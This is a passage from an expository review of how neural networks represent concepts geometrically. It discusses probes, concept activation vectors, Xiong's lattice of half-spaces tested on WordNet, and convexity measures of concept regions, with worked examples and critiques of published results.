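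Another useful control is an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe could predict the sentiment of film reviews with some success from the activations of a language model with random weights. Such a model has learned nothing about sentiment, but its activations still depend on the words in the review. A region found in a trained model should therefore separate unseen examples better than regions found by the same procedure in randomised copies. Twenty copies are enough for a basic test, because if none does as well as the trained model, the *p*-value is 1/21, or just under 5%.

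### A sharp change

To look for a boundary, researchers can follow a straight line from a network's activation for a bird to its activation for a boat, recording the output along the way. The output usually changes continuously, so a boundary is sharp only in the sense that the output changes faster there than along the rest of the path, or than along an equally long path between two birds.

The softmax can make a graded concept look sharp. Suppose the score for "bird" minus the score for "boat" falls at a constant rate from 10 to −10 along a path. The probability of "bird" stays above 90% for the first 39% of the path and drops below 10% by 61%. The probability curve looks like a boundary between two plateaus, although the difference in scores follows a straight line. Measuring the scores themselves, or the activations at later layers, is safer.

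Averaging over many paths can make a sharp boundary look gradual, because each path may cross it at a different point. Shepard gave a similar explanation for graded responses to sharply bounded categories. To tell whether a boundary is sharp, researchers need to examine individual paths.

The points along a straight path may also be unlike any activation that real inputs produce. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) describes a study design that avoids this problem by changing the text instead of the activations. Each prompt has eight slots, some with clues about a target concept and the rest with descriptions of other concepts. The study tests whether the model's response is all-or-none as the number of clues increases. If "heron" were a sharply bounded region, one additional clue should produce most of the change. The clues would have to appear in different orders,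 in case one of them is enough to identify the concept by itself.

### Shape and the convex hull

A claim that a region has a simple shape needs a measure of simplicity and the score expected by chance. Tětková and colleagues take pairs of activations with the same label, place ten points on the segment between them, run the rest of the network from each point, and count how many keep the label. They also use a second measure, based on paths through neighbouring data points, on which random labels score about 25% with four classes and 9% with ten. A score of 25% on this measure is therefore about chance with four classes but well above chance with ten.

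A simpler test might be to check whether new birds fall inside the convex hull of the known birds, but this fails in high dimensions. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem that shows why. If points are spread evenly through a ball of *d* dimensions and *d* is large, a new point will almost certainly fall outside the hull of the sample unless the sample has more than about 2^(*d*/2)/*d* points. That is about 11 trillion points for 100 dimensions, and a number with more than 600 digits for 4,096.

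Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. They used a trained image classifier to compute 512-dimensional activations for ImageNet photographs, and kept only a few dimensions chosen at random. With 10 dimensions, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 20 dimensions the figure was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. The share can fall like this even if the data vary in only a few ways, because it depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains all the data.

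If the region for "bird" is the convex hull of the birds seen so far, almost every new bird lies outside it, which looks like a serious objection to convex concept regions.

However, the hull is only the smallest convex set that contains the sample, and the concept's region could be much larger. The ball in the theorem is convex and contains every new point, although almost none of them fall inside the sample's hull. A half-space could also contain all birds, including those not in the sample. So the result implies that a region is hard to recover from examples, but it isn't evidence against the region being convex.

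Engineers who use hulls to mark where a model's predictions are reliable have had the same problem, and *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) discusses enlarging the hull as a remedy. For concept regions, it seems better to test segments between pairs of examples, as Tětková and colleagues do, because this uses the network's response and needs no hull. Two-dimensional plots can't replace such tests. When Balestriero and colleagues plotted the corners of high-dimensional cubes, all the standard plotting methods they tried failed to preserve the fact that no corner lies in the hull of the others.

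### The effect of crossing

Researchers can test whether a boundary affects a model's output by steering an activation in equal steps along a line that enters the region for "bird". If the concept is a region, the step that crosses the boundary should change the output more than the next step inside. On the direction account, each step adds the same amount to the concept's coefficient, so all the steps should have about the same effect. The steps being compared should lie on one line because stretching the space keeps them equal there, but can make equal steps in different directions unequal.

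An effect that levels off isn't enough to establish a boundary, because a graded direction can produce the same pattern. Transformers typically rescale activations before using them, so each further step along a direction has less effect. For example, if an activation has length 10 and a perpendicular concept direction is added in steps of 10, the component along that direction after rescaling to length 1 is 0.71 after one step, 0.89 after two and 0.95 after three. If the concept is a region, the effect should also be weak before the activation reaches the boundary.

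The evidence would be stronger if several consequences changed together. Moving an activation into the "bird" region should make the model more likely to mention nests, feathers and eggs. A shared boundary is a good explanation if these likelihoods all change at the same place. If each changes at a different place, the model may just be applying several thresholds to one graded quantity.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that artificial changes to activations can produce a misleading positive result by switching on pathways that the model doesn't normally use. Researchers should therefore check that moving between activations from real inputs has a similar effect. A negative result can also mislead, because another pathway may compensate for the change.

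### Agreement

If a concept region is a property of the model rather than of the sample used to find it, two probes trained on different samples of birds should find nearly the same region. The probes should be compared by the labels they give to new activations rather than by their directions, because when activations occupy only part of the space, two probes can point in quite different directions and still agree on nearly every activation that occurs.

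Agreement between methods helps show that a boundary did not come from the observer's labels. For example, *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) divides a language model's activations into regions without using concept labels. If one of those regions contained the same activations as a probe's region for "bird", the labels could not have created the grouping, although a person would still have to name it.

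The result should also survive harmless changes of coordinates, as flat boundaries and convexity do. Rotation and uniform scaling don't affect the neighbour-based measure used by Tětková and colleagues, but stretching a single axis can, because it can change which points are neighbours. Anyone who bases a claim on that measure also needs a reason to trust distances in the latent space.

### Concepts without a sharp edge

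Some concepts would fail the test for a sharp change even in people. There is no height at which a person suddenly becomes tall, and the standard differs between jockeys and basketball players. The differing standards are easy to accommodate, because "tall for the group", like "taller than", is a half-space in a space of pairs of heights, but the lack of a sharp edge is harder to accommodate. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) therefore includes hate speech, alongside better-defined classes, to study how networks separate concepts with unclear boundaries.

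One response is to replace the single region with nested regions, one for each degree of membership, as Tull and colleagues do for human concepts. For "tall", these would be half-spaces with parallel boundaries. But setting different thresholds along a single direction gives exactly the same half-spaces, so no experiment could distinguish the region account of such a concept from the direction account.

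A graded concept limited on both sides, such as "lukewarm", is a more informative test. If a layer represents temperature as a direction, "lukewarm" could be a band across it, with cold on one side and hot on the other. But "lukewarm" could also have its own direction. Suppose cold, lukewarm and hot water have activations at (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Only lukewarm water then falls in the half-space where the second coordinate is above 0.5, so a single threshold is enough to separate it from the other two.

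Steering could distinguish these possibilities. If "lukewarm" is a band between cold and hot, moving the activation straight from cold to hot should make the model describe the water as lukewarm on the way. If "lukewarm" has its own direction, as in the example, the straight path runs along the horizontal axis and never enters the "lukewarm" half-space.

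## Concepts bounded by flat surfaces

The simplest region a concept could occupy is a half-space. Researchers have long fitted flat boundaries to networks' activations, but mostly to find directions, ignoring the boundaries' positions. Xiong's Lattice Representation Hypothesis keeps the positions and combines several boundaries to define concepts such as "bird".

### One boundary

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector. To find one for "striped", a researcher runs photographs of striped objects and random photographs through an image classifier, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear probe to separate the two groups. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to the probe's boundary (its normal) and points toward the striped side.

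Kim and colleagues then measured how fast the network's score for "zebra" changes as the activation of a zebra photograph moves slightly along this vector. They summarise the results as the fraction of zebra photographs for which the score rises. A fraction near 1 suggests that stripes count towards "zebra", and one near 0.5 suggests no consistent effect. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether stripes count towards "zebra" from whether the layer encodes stripes at all, which depends on how accurately the boundary separates the examples.

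Any two sets of photographs will produce a vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore refitted the boundary many times, typically 500, with different random photographs, and kept a concept only if its average score differed significantly from 0.5. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) warn in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that the score may still be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another. More random photographs make the vector steadier, but if moving toward the concept barely changes the network's output, a tiny change in the vector can still turn a slight rise into a slight fall. Schnoor and colleagues address this by replacing the yes-or-no count with a graded one.

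### What the threshold adds

The slope of the zebra score along a vector doesn't depend on where the boundary lies, so Kim and colleagues didn't need the threshold once they had the vector. But without a threshold, a vector can only rank inputs. When they sorted photographs of stripes by similarity to a vector for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes. The ranking reveals an association between the two concepts, but it doesn't separate the CEO-like photographs from the rest. Yao and colleagues describe the linear representation hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations count as the same. In those terms, dropping the threshold means counting all parallel boundaries as the same representation.

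One reason to drop it is that it depends on how many examples of each kind the researcher collects. Examples of a concept are usually scarce and random examples are nearly free, so Wenkmann and Garreau study what happens when the number of random examples, *N*, grows and the concept examples stay the same. They fit the model

probability of "striped" = σ(*a* + *w* · *h*)

where *h* is the activation and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. The direction *w* settles down, with a variance that shrinks roughly as 1/*N*. The constant *a* falls without limit, because the random examples increasingly outnumber the striped ones. Under their assumptions, e^*a* ends up proportional to 1/*N*, so ten times as many random examples lower *a* by about 2.3. An activation that had a 90% probability of being striped would then have 47% and fall outside the half-space, although nothing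 in the network has changed.

Thresholds also transfer badly to new kinds of text. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes that distinguish correct from incorrect versions of medical facts. The probes' ranking held up when the wording changed from that of textbooks to that of patients or clinical notes, but a threshold tuned on one style did not suit another. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) found a similar pattern in probes that predict whether a model will solve a problem. A probe trained on English could still rank many problems in other languages, but the same score corresponded to different success rates across languages.

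A possible explanation is that changing the wording or language shifts all the activations by a similar amount. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) illustrates that activations can cluster around a point away from the origin, and subtracts their average to improve the steering vector. If each language has its own average, a boundary fitted to English will be misplaced for the others, and subtracting each language's average might correct this. The concept would then be a half-space relative to the average rather than a fixed region of the latent space. These results support a shared direction more strongly than a shared boundary.

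The best direction for a concept depends on its purpose. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows that the normal of the best separating boundary can differ from the direction in which the concept moves activations. Suppose a concept moves activations by (1, 0). Both coordinates also contain independent noise of variance 1, and unrelated concepts add a random multiple of (1, 1), again with variance 1. The best boundary then has the normal (2, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate cancels part of the variation from the unrelated concepts.

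Pahde and colleagues tested image classifiers with artificial concepts, such as timestamps added to photographs of skin. Fitted boundaries were better at separating examples with the concept from examples without it, but the difference between the two groups' average activations was closer to the concept's actual direction. A fitted boundary is therefore the better choice for marking out a region, and the difference of averages is better for steering the model.

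### Concepts from a table

The Lattice Representation Hypothesis combines half-spaces with formal concept analysis, a mathematical method for deriving concepts from a table of objects and attributes. The following table is adapted from an example by Xiong.

| | Flies | Hunts | Swims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | yes | no | no |
| Eagle | yes | yes | no |
| Wolf | no | yes | no |
| Snake | no | yes | yes |
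| Fish | no | no | yes |

A formal concept consists of a set of objects, called its extent, and a set of attributes, called its intent. The intent contains exactly the attributes that all the objects share, and the extent contains exactly the objects that have all those attributes. The dove and the eagle share only flight, and no other animal in the table flies, so {dove, eagle} and {flies} form a concept. The dove alone is not an extent, because its only attribute is flight, which the eagle also has.

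One concept lies below another if its extent is smaller and its intent therefore larger. This table has seven concepts. The top one contains every animal and requires no attributes, and the bottom one requires all three attributes and contains no animals. The concepts form a lattice, meaning that any two have a meet, the broadest concept below both, and a join, the narrowest concept above both. The meet of "flies" and "hunts" contains the eagle. The eagle and the snake share only hunting, so the join of their concepts is "hunts", which also includes the wolf. A join can therefore be larger than the union of the two extents.

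Formal concept analysis can also find concepts that have no common name. In *From Tokens to Lattices*, Xiong and Staab (2025) used BERT, an early language model, to fill in such tables by completing sentences such as "The ___ is an animal that can ___". A table of regions and their official languages produced the concept of regions where both German and French are official, which includes Switzerland, Luxembourg and Belgium. Their method used BERT's output probabilities, so it didn't show where the concepts lie in BERT's latent space.

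### Several boundaries

Xiong's later proposal gives each attribute a direction *d* and a threshold *τ* in the latent space. An object with activation *v* has the attribute to the degree

σ(α(*v* · *d* − *τ*))

where a larger α makes the boundary sharper. A concept is then the intersection of the half-spaces for all the attributes in its intent. This differs from an account in which the vectors of a category's members span a polytope, because here the attributes set the boundaries.

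In a plane, let (1, 0) be the direction for "has feathers", with threshold 2, and (0, 1) the direction for "can fly", with threshold 1. If birds are things that have both attributes, "bird" is the region where the first coordinate is above 2 and the second is above 1. A robin at (3, 2) is inside it. A penguin at (5, 0.5) is outside, because it passes the threshold for feathers but not for flight. With α = 2, the robin has both attributes to degree 0.88, while the penguin has feathers to degree 0.998 and flight to degree 0.27.

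No single direction would classify these two animals in the same way for the same reason. In an intersection of half-spaces, a surplus of one attribute never makes up for a shortage of another. Along the direction (1, 1), however, the penguin scores 5.5 and the robin only 5, because the penguin's surplus of feathers makes up for its lack of flight. Another direction could rank the robin higher, but a large enough surplus of one attribute would still make up for a shortage of the other, unless the direction ignored one of them altogether.

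Subtracting (2, 1) from every point sets both thresholds to zero. The robin moves to (1, 1) and the penguin to (3, −0.5), so the signs of the coordinates show which attributes each animal has. "Bird" becomes the upper right quarter of the plane. After such a shift, every concept is a cone, which means multiplying an activation in the region by any positive number keeps it in the region.

A cone of this kind can't represent a band such as "lukewarm". Suppose a layer represents temperature along a line and "lukewarm" means between 20 and 40 degrees. The lower limit has direction 1 and threshold 20, and the upper limit has direction −1 and threshold −40. No single shift sets both thresholds to zero, because the first needs a shift of 20 and the second a shift of 40. Xiong's general definition includes thresholds, so it allows bands and closed polytopes, which the simplified form without thresholds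 excludes.

### Penguins, bats and everything else

Xiong offers flight, feathers and laying eggs as attributes that might define "bird", which would exclude penguins. Formal concept analysis can include penguins if the table counts them as birds. Flight then drops out of the intent because not all birds share it. In the drawing, "bird" becomes the half-plane to the right of 2, which includes the penguin. But flight is then irrelevant to being a bird, and the penguin, with its higher score for feathers, becomes a better example than the robin. The hard definition cannot represent attributes that are typical of a concept but not required.

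"Bird or bat" is harder to express. A bat at (1, 3) flies but has no feathers. If birds are feathered fliers, the narrowest concept that covers both is "can fly", which also includes bees. Adding the attribute "has fur" doesn't help, because all the attributes in an intent are required, so it can't express "feathers or fur". The union of the regions for feathered fliers and furry fliers would exclude bees, but in general it isn't convex, so it can't be an intersection of half-spaces.

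"Not a bird" has a similar problem. Xiong describes negation as crossing the relevant boundary, which works for a single attribute because the other side of a hyperplane is also a half-space. But an animal can fall outside "bird" by lacking feathers, flight or both, so the region for "not a bird" is L-shaped. The penguin at (5, 0.5) and the bat at (1, 3) both lie in this region, but the point halfway between them, (3, 1.75), lies inside "bird". A curved boundary or a union of several regions could fit some of these shapes, but either would lose the simple link between a concept and its list of attributes.

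### Measuring inclusion

If every attribute that "bird" requires is also one that "eagle" requires, the region for "eagle" lies inside the region for "bird". Real activations rarely satisfy such rules exactly, so Xiong uses a graded inclusion score. Each concept gets a profile, which lists the average dot product of its activations with each attribute direction. Xiong scales the whole list to length 1. If the profiles of A and B have entries *a*₁, *a*₂, … and *b*₁, *b*₂, …, the degree to which A falls under B is

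[φ(*b*₁)σ(*a*₁) + φ(*b*₂)σ(*a*₂) + …] / [φ(*b*₁) + φ(*b*₂) + …]

where φ(*x*) = ln(1 + e^*x*). The score is a weighted average of how well A satisfies each attribute, with the most weight on the attributes that are strong in B.

Suppose the profile of "bird" has equal entries for feathers and flight, both 0.71 after scaling. The robin then scores 0.67 and the penguin 0.59, so this version gives the penguin partial credit. However, the robin has the same profile as "bird", so "bird" also scores 0.67 for falling under itself. Since no entry can exceed 1, the score can never exceed σ(1), or 0.73. With 100 attributes of similar strength, nearly all scores would be close to 0.5.

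The score can therefore rank pairs of concepts, but deciding whether one falls under another requires a cut-off within a narrow range. Even a cut-off does not guarantee a proper hierarchy. The profiles (0.71, 0.71) and (0.8, 0.6) each score about 0.67 for falling under the other, so a cut-off of 0.6 would place two different concepts below each other.

### The rules for meet and join

The meet of two concepts must satisfy the requirements of both, so its intent includes all the attributes of each. The join requires only the attributes they share. Xiong's region definition of the meet follows this rule, and the appendix's proof follows it for both operations. For profiles, however, Xiong takes the smaller of the two entries for each attribute to get the meet, and the larger to get the join.

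This is backwards, because the meet should take the larger value for each entry. Suppose the profile for flying animals is 0.8 for flight and −0.6 for hunting, and the profile for hunting animals is −0.6 for flight and 0.8 for hunting. Their meet should describe animals that do both. The larger entries, 0.8 and 0.8, describe such animals, while the smaller entries, −0.6 and −0.6, describe animals that do neither. Taking the smaller value would be correct if the two numbers were instead the degrees to which one particular animal belongs to each group.

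The region definition of the join doesn't work either. Xiong defines the join as the union of the two regions, which usually isn't an intersection of half-spaces, and suggests approximating the union by the conic hull of the attribute directions. The hull is the set of all sums of non-negative multiples of those directions. For (1, 0) and (0, 1), the hull is the upper right quarter of the plane, which is the meet of the two half-planes. Their join is the whole plane, because they have no attribute in common.

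These errors are easy to correct and don't undermine the idea of a concept as an intersection. But they affect how to interpret the experiments on meets and joins, because the scores Xiong describes for those experiments use the reversed rule.

### The WordNet experiments

Xiong tested the hypothesis on five domains from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of broader and narrower terms. WordNet doesn't list attributes, so Xiong used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to propose attributes for each domain and label every object as having or lacking each one, which produced about 2.7 million labels. To represent an object, Xiong averaged the final-layer activations for its name and synonyms in three other language models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B.

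The method for finding an attribute's direction resembles the fitted boundaries that Pahde and colleagues studied. It takes the difference between the average of the objects with the attribute and the average of those without it, then adjusts for the spread within each group. The threshold is halfway between the two groups' average scores. This midpoint doesn't shift when one group grows, unlike the constant in Wenkmann and Garreau's model. However, it is the best choice only if the groups have similar sizes and spreads.

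The first experiment tested whether the half-spaces reproduced GPT-4o's labels. The second used the inclusion score to predict which WordNet concepts fall under others. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B as F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of actual positives found). A perfect score is 100. The baseline uses simple averages instead of fitted directions.

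| Domain | Objects | Attributes | Labels: half-spaces | Labels: baseline | Hierarchy: half-spaces | Hierarchy: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 7,342 | 100 | 82.5 | 63.7 | 77.1 | 66.7 |
| Plants | 7,704 | 145 | 82.4 | 63.3 | 70.4 | 63.8 |
| Food | 2,506 | 184 | 80.1 | 68.1 | 75.4 | 55.7 |
| Events | 1,009 | 60 | 71.5 | 63.9 | 68.3 | 59.1 |
| Cognition | 2,802 | 107 | 75.0 | 68.4 | 69.6 | 56.8 |

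Random predictions scored 45–50 on the labels. Gemma's results were similar to Llama's, with a best score of 83.2 on the labels for both animals and plants. Mistral did somewhat worse, especially on the hierarchy. Xiong reports that the fitted directions beat the baseline in every domain, but the hierarchy results include one exception, plants, where Mistral scored 57.1 and its baseline 60.5. Larger Llama models, up to 70B, did only slightly better on physical domains but much better on events and cognition.

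The label scores show that a flat boundary is enough to read many attributes. Xiong describes clear margins around the thresholds for some animal attributes, but an average F1 of 82 implies a good deal of overlap. Errors also accumulate when a concept combines attributes. If three attribute readings were each correct 85% of the time, with independent errors, all three would be correct only 61% of the time.

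GPT-4o's role limits the conclusions further. A high score means that one language model's activations match another's answers. The models learned from largely similar text, so they may share mistakes, and a shared mistake counts as a success. GPT-4o also chose the attributes, and it may have chosen ones that language models represent clearly. Most labels for an attribute such as "can fly" are probably correct, so the results still have some value. The hierarchy results are better evidence because people built WordNet's hierarchy, although the directions used for the predictions still come from GPT-4o's labels.

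To test the meet and join, Xiong sampled 200 pairs of concepts per domain and ranked candidate answers. The method beat both baselines in all five domains, but the published examples are less convincing. The top candidates for the meet of "horse" and "zebra" are "horse", "pony", "stallion" and "mare", none of which is a kind of zebra. Those for "dog" and "wolf" are mostly words for dogs. The joins look better, with "predator", "animal" and "canine" for "dog" and "wolf", but the list for "sparrow" and "robin" includes "beak" and "nest". The operations may be finding related words rather than intersections and generalisations.

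Xiong proves that directions and thresholds always generate a lattice, and acknowledges in the appendix that this is a standard result of formal concept analysis once the table is fixed. Random directions with random thresholds would also produce a lattice, so it is evidence about the model only if it agrees with an independent hierarchy. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues found that random data could produce results similar to those of a prominent earlier paper on how language models represent concepts, which is a reason for caution about such geometric results.

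Untrained copies of the models and held-out families of related objects would be useful controls here too, because many WordNet names share words, as the names of several shepherd dog breeds do.

The experiments also test only whether attributes can be read from activations. Xiong's definition of an attribute direction further requires that adding the direction make the attribute more likely and leave causally unrelated attributes unchanged. Xiong suggests steering towards a meet to impose two attributes at once, but doesn't test it. Testing this could help distinguish the accounts. If "bird" is an intersection, pushing an activation across the boundary for flight should change the model's behaviour most when the activation already passes the threshold for feathers. If the two attributes add up along one direction, the effect should not depend on feathers in this way.

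The dependence on GPT-4o would be easier to remove. For their earlier work on BERT, Xiong and Staab compiled a table of animals and 25 behaviours by hand. BERT's top fill-in-the-blank answer was correct only about 8% of the time on this table, compared with up to 75% for official languages. The model and method were too different to compare these results directly with the later scores, but fitting half-spaces to the handmade table would show how well half-spaces match labels that no language model supplied.

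## Whether concept regions are convex or scattered

Xiong defines regions as intersections of half-spaces, which are always convex. Tětková and colleagues instead measured the shape of the regions that networks use for classes of objects, sounds and texts, and report that they are largely convex. Crabbé and van der Schaar argued in *Concept Activation Regions* (2022) that the examples of a concept may lie in several separate clusters. Both can be true, because one convex region can contain several clusters with empty space between them.

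### Two scores for convexity

The Euclidean score is the fraction of evenly spaced points between two activations of the same class that keep the label, averaged over many pairs.

The graph score uses paths through the data instead of straight lines, because the activations may lie on a curved surface that straight lines would leave. Tětková and colleagues link each activation to its ten nearest neighbours and find the shortest route along these links between two activations of the same class. The pair's score is the fraction of activations along the route, excluding the two ends, that belong to that class. A directly linked pair scores 1, and a pair with no route between them scores 0.

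Suppose three birds lie at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, a boat lies at 2, and only neighbours on the line are linked. The birds at 0 and 1 are linked, so that pair scores 1. The route from 0 to 3 passes one bird and one boat, so that pair scores 0.5. The route from 1 to 3 passes only the boat, so that pair scores 0. The graph score is the average, 0.5. For the Euclidean score, suppose the network labels every point between 1.5 and 2.5 as a boat. The same pairs then score 1, 0.6 and 0.4, which average 0.67.

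The Euclidean score is higher here because points close to a bird usually keep the label "bird", even when a boat lies further along the line. A high Euclidean score is therefore weaker evidence of convexity than it seems. With random labels, the graph score should be about 1/*C* for *C* classes, because each activation on a route has a 1 in *C* chance of sharing the label. The 2023 version of the study gives random baselines only for the graph score, which makes the Euclidean scores harder to interpret.

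The graph and Euclidean scores can disagree in either direction. A crescent of birds would have a high graph score, because routes can follow the curve, but a low Euclidean score if the space inside the curve belongs to another class. Two distant clusters of birds on the same side of a flat boundary would have a perfect Euclidean score but could have a low graph score, because the route between them might pass through other classes or not exist. The correlation between the two scores was 0.57 across the classes Tětková and colleagues tested.

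### Why the last layer is always convex

At the last layer before a softmax output, the Euclidean score is 100% whatever the network has learned. At any point on the straight line between two activations, each class's score is a weighted average of its scores at the two ends, with the same weights for every class, so a class with the highest score at both ends also has the highest score in between. For example, if the scores for bird, boat and plane are 5, 4 and 0 at one end and 3, 0 and 2 at the other, then halfway between they are 4, 2 and 1.

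The proof applies only to regions defined by the network's own labels. If the network mistakes some birds for planes, the set of activations for actual birds may not be convex, even at this layer. The result also applies to one network at a time, because each network divides its space using its own output weights (*Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, 2026). It therefore doesn't guarantee that averaging "bird" activations from two networks produces another "bird" activation.

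Earlier layers are different because functions such as ReLU can bend the segment before it reaches the output. Only these layers can provide evidence of convexity, and the ones near the end are probably a weak test, because if the remaining layers change an activation only slightly, the regions just before them will be almost convex too.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), which studies the vision model DINO, gives a reason to expect some convexity throughout a transformer. An attention head outputs a weighted average of a set of vectors, with positive weights that add up to 1, so its output lies in the convex hull of those vectors. But the vectors depend on the input, so each photograph of a bird has its own hull, and the activations for all birds need not fill one convex region.

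### Results for five kinds of data

Tětková and colleagues measured both scores layer by layer in five networks pretrained on unlabelled data. They compared each pretrained network, with a linear classifier added to its last layer, to a fine-tuned copy whose own weights were also trained on the labels. The table gives the set-ups and accuracies from the 2023 version. Its last column is the pretrained network's average graph score under random labels.

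| Data | Network | Classes | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Random graph score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (ImageNet) | data2vec | 1,000 kinds of object | 46.8% | 83.6% | 0.13% |
| Movement from wrist sensors | A residual network | 4 levels of activity | 72.2% | 77.0% | 25.05% |
| Speech | wav2vec 2.0 | 10 spoken digits | 64% | 99.9% | 9.15% |
| Newsgroup posts | RoBERTa | 20 topics | 60% | 69% | 5.13% |
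| Blood cell images | I-JEPA | 8 cell types | 85.3% | 93.5% | 12.74% |

The scores were well above the random baselines in all five domains, and fine-tuning generally raised them. In the blood cell network, for example, the graph score levelled off at 78.4% before fine-tuning and 98.9% afterwards. In the movement network, the Euclidean score was about 80% at the first layer measured.

The increase from fine-tuning isn't surprising, since training a network to separate classes should gather the members of each class together. The pretrained networks are more informative because they had not learned from the labels. However, the linear classifier added to the pretrained image network misclassified more than half of the photographs, so the regions measured in that network are those of the classifier's predicted classes, which may differ a good deal from the actual classes.

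The results for text are also mixed. In pretrained RoBERTa, the Euclidean score rose sharply in the second half of the network while the graph score stayed roughly level. Topics with higher Euclidean scores did not tend to have higher graph scores. Tětková and colleagues suggest that the topics' regions are disconnected, which would fit scattered clusters.

### Convexity and later accuracy

Gärdenfors argues that convex regions are easier to learn. If so, classes that are more convex before fine-tuning should be easier to recognise after it. In *Peeking inside AI brains*, Jensen's (2025) report on the version of the study published that year in *Nature Communications*, lead researcher Lars Kai Hansen suggests that convexity could indicate a model's potential for particular tasks.

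In the supplement to that version, Tětková and colleagues compared the 1,000 ImageNet classes and found a modest correlation (0.265) between a class's graph score before fine-tuning, averaged over the layers, and its accuracy afterwards. With so many classes, this is very unlikely to be chance, but convexity explains only about 7% of the variation in accuracy.

In straight-line fits for each domain, the last layer's graph convexity score explained 7% of the variation in recall for photographs, 18% for blood cells, 12% for text and less than 1% for sound. It explained 69% for movement, but that fit used only four activity levels, and four unrelated pairs of numbers would fit a line at least that well about one time in six.

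The figure for all domains combined was 27%. This probably overstates the connection, because graph scores depend on the number of classes and the amount of data, and accuracy also differs between domains. A line fitted to the combined data can therefore reflect differences between domains, such as photographs and blood cells, rather than differences between convex and non-convex classes.

Even a strong correlation would not show that convexity helps a network learn. Photographs of one class may look more alike than those of another, which would make the first class both compact in latent space and easy to recognise. The networks were also fine-tuned on large labelled datasets, so the experiment doesn't test Gärdenfors's more specific claim about learning from a few examples.

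Another experiment in the supplement suggests that a high graph score may show little more than that a class forms a distinct group. Tětková and colleagues grouped the activations of 5,000 photographs from 100 classes in 24 ways, using standard clustering methods that ignore the labels. They treated each cluster as a class and calculated its graph score, adjusted for the number of clusters. This score had a correlation of 0.91 with the clusters' agreement with the ImageNet labels and 0.86 with the silhouette coefficient, a common measure of how compact and well separated clusters are.

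### Convexity and human similarity judgements

A class's region in a network could be convex without resembling the region the class occupies in human similarity space. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, compared convexity with alignment to human judgments using THINGS, a collection of photographs of everyday objects. People had chosen the odd one out from sets of three photographs. The researchers picked a network's odd one out by finding the two activations with the most similar directions and rejecting the third. Random choices would match people's a third of the time, and people agree with each other 67% of the time.

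The study covered 12 vision transformers, half of them fine-tuned. It measured the graph convexity of 27 broad categories that people chose, not of the networks' own decision regions. In the first half of the layers, the correlation between convexity and agreement with people was 0.91. In the second half, it was 0.4 for the pretrained models and −0.54 for the fine-tuned ones.

The correlation of 0.91 is weaker evidence than it seems, because both quantities rise with depth in the early layers, and any two quantities that did so would be correlated. The two can also diverge in the last layers. In one pretrained model, the last layer's graph score was 56.5%, far above the level for random labels, but its odd-one-out choices matched people's only 34.7% of the time, barely better than chance.

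Dorszewski and colleagues then tested how increasing a network's agreement with people affects its graph score. They multiplied the activations by a matrix and added a constant vector, both chosen to make the network's odd-one-out choices match people's. At the last layer, agreement rose by about 14 percentage points on average in both the pretrained and the fine-tuned models. The graph score rose by 3.1 points in the pretrained models but fell by 2.5 points in the fine-tuned ones.

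A transformation of this kind preserves Euclidean convexity unless it collapses the space into fewer dimensions, so these results are about distances in latent space. They give no evidence that regions become more convex as a network's judgements become more like human ones.

### Concepts scattered over clusters

Crabbé and van der Schaar see it as a limitation that concept activation vectors require a flat boundary between examples with and without a concept. Training a network to recognise animals encourages it to separate tigers, zebras, lions and cows from each other, but doesn't obviously encourage it to put tigers and zebras on one side of a flat boundary just because both have stripes.

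Suppose that in a plane, tigers lie near (1, 1), zebras near (−1, −1), lions near (1, −1) and cows near (−1, 1). The two axes separate the four animals, but no straight line separates the striped animals from the others, because the striped animals are at opposite corners of a square. This is one of the two labellings of a square's corners that Cover's count excludes. The network still distinguishes stripes in a sense, since no cluster mixes striped and unstriped animals.

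Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore require only that activations close together in a dense part of the space agree on whether the concept is present. They call the part of the space where it is mostly present a concept activation region. To find one, they first define the density of a concept at an activation *h*:

density = average closeness of *h* to examples with the concept − average closeness of *h* to examples without it

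A kernel is a function that measures closeness, such as exp(−*d*²/2), where *d* is the distance. With one example of each animal, a new tiger at (1, 1) has a closeness of 1 to the known tiger, 0.02 to the zebra, and 0.14 to both the lion and the cow. Its density for stripes is 0.51 − 0.14 = 0.37. The density is positive in the upper right and lower left quarters of the plane and negative in the other two, so the region for stripes has two parts that touch only at the origin.

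In practice, Crabbé and van der Schaar draw the boundary with a support vector classifier. This also adds up closeness to examples, but it gives each example its own weight and ignores those that don't affect the boundary. The region depends only on distances, so rotating the latent space doesn't change it, though stretching one axis may.

They tested the method on networks that recognise handwritten digits, abnormal heartbeats and 200 species of bird. The concepts included "loop" for digits and 112 visual attributes, such as wing colour, for birds. They trained the classifiers for each concept on 200 examples that had the concept and 200 that did not. On unseen examples, the kernel classifiers were substantially more accurate than the linear ones, especially in the deeper layers.

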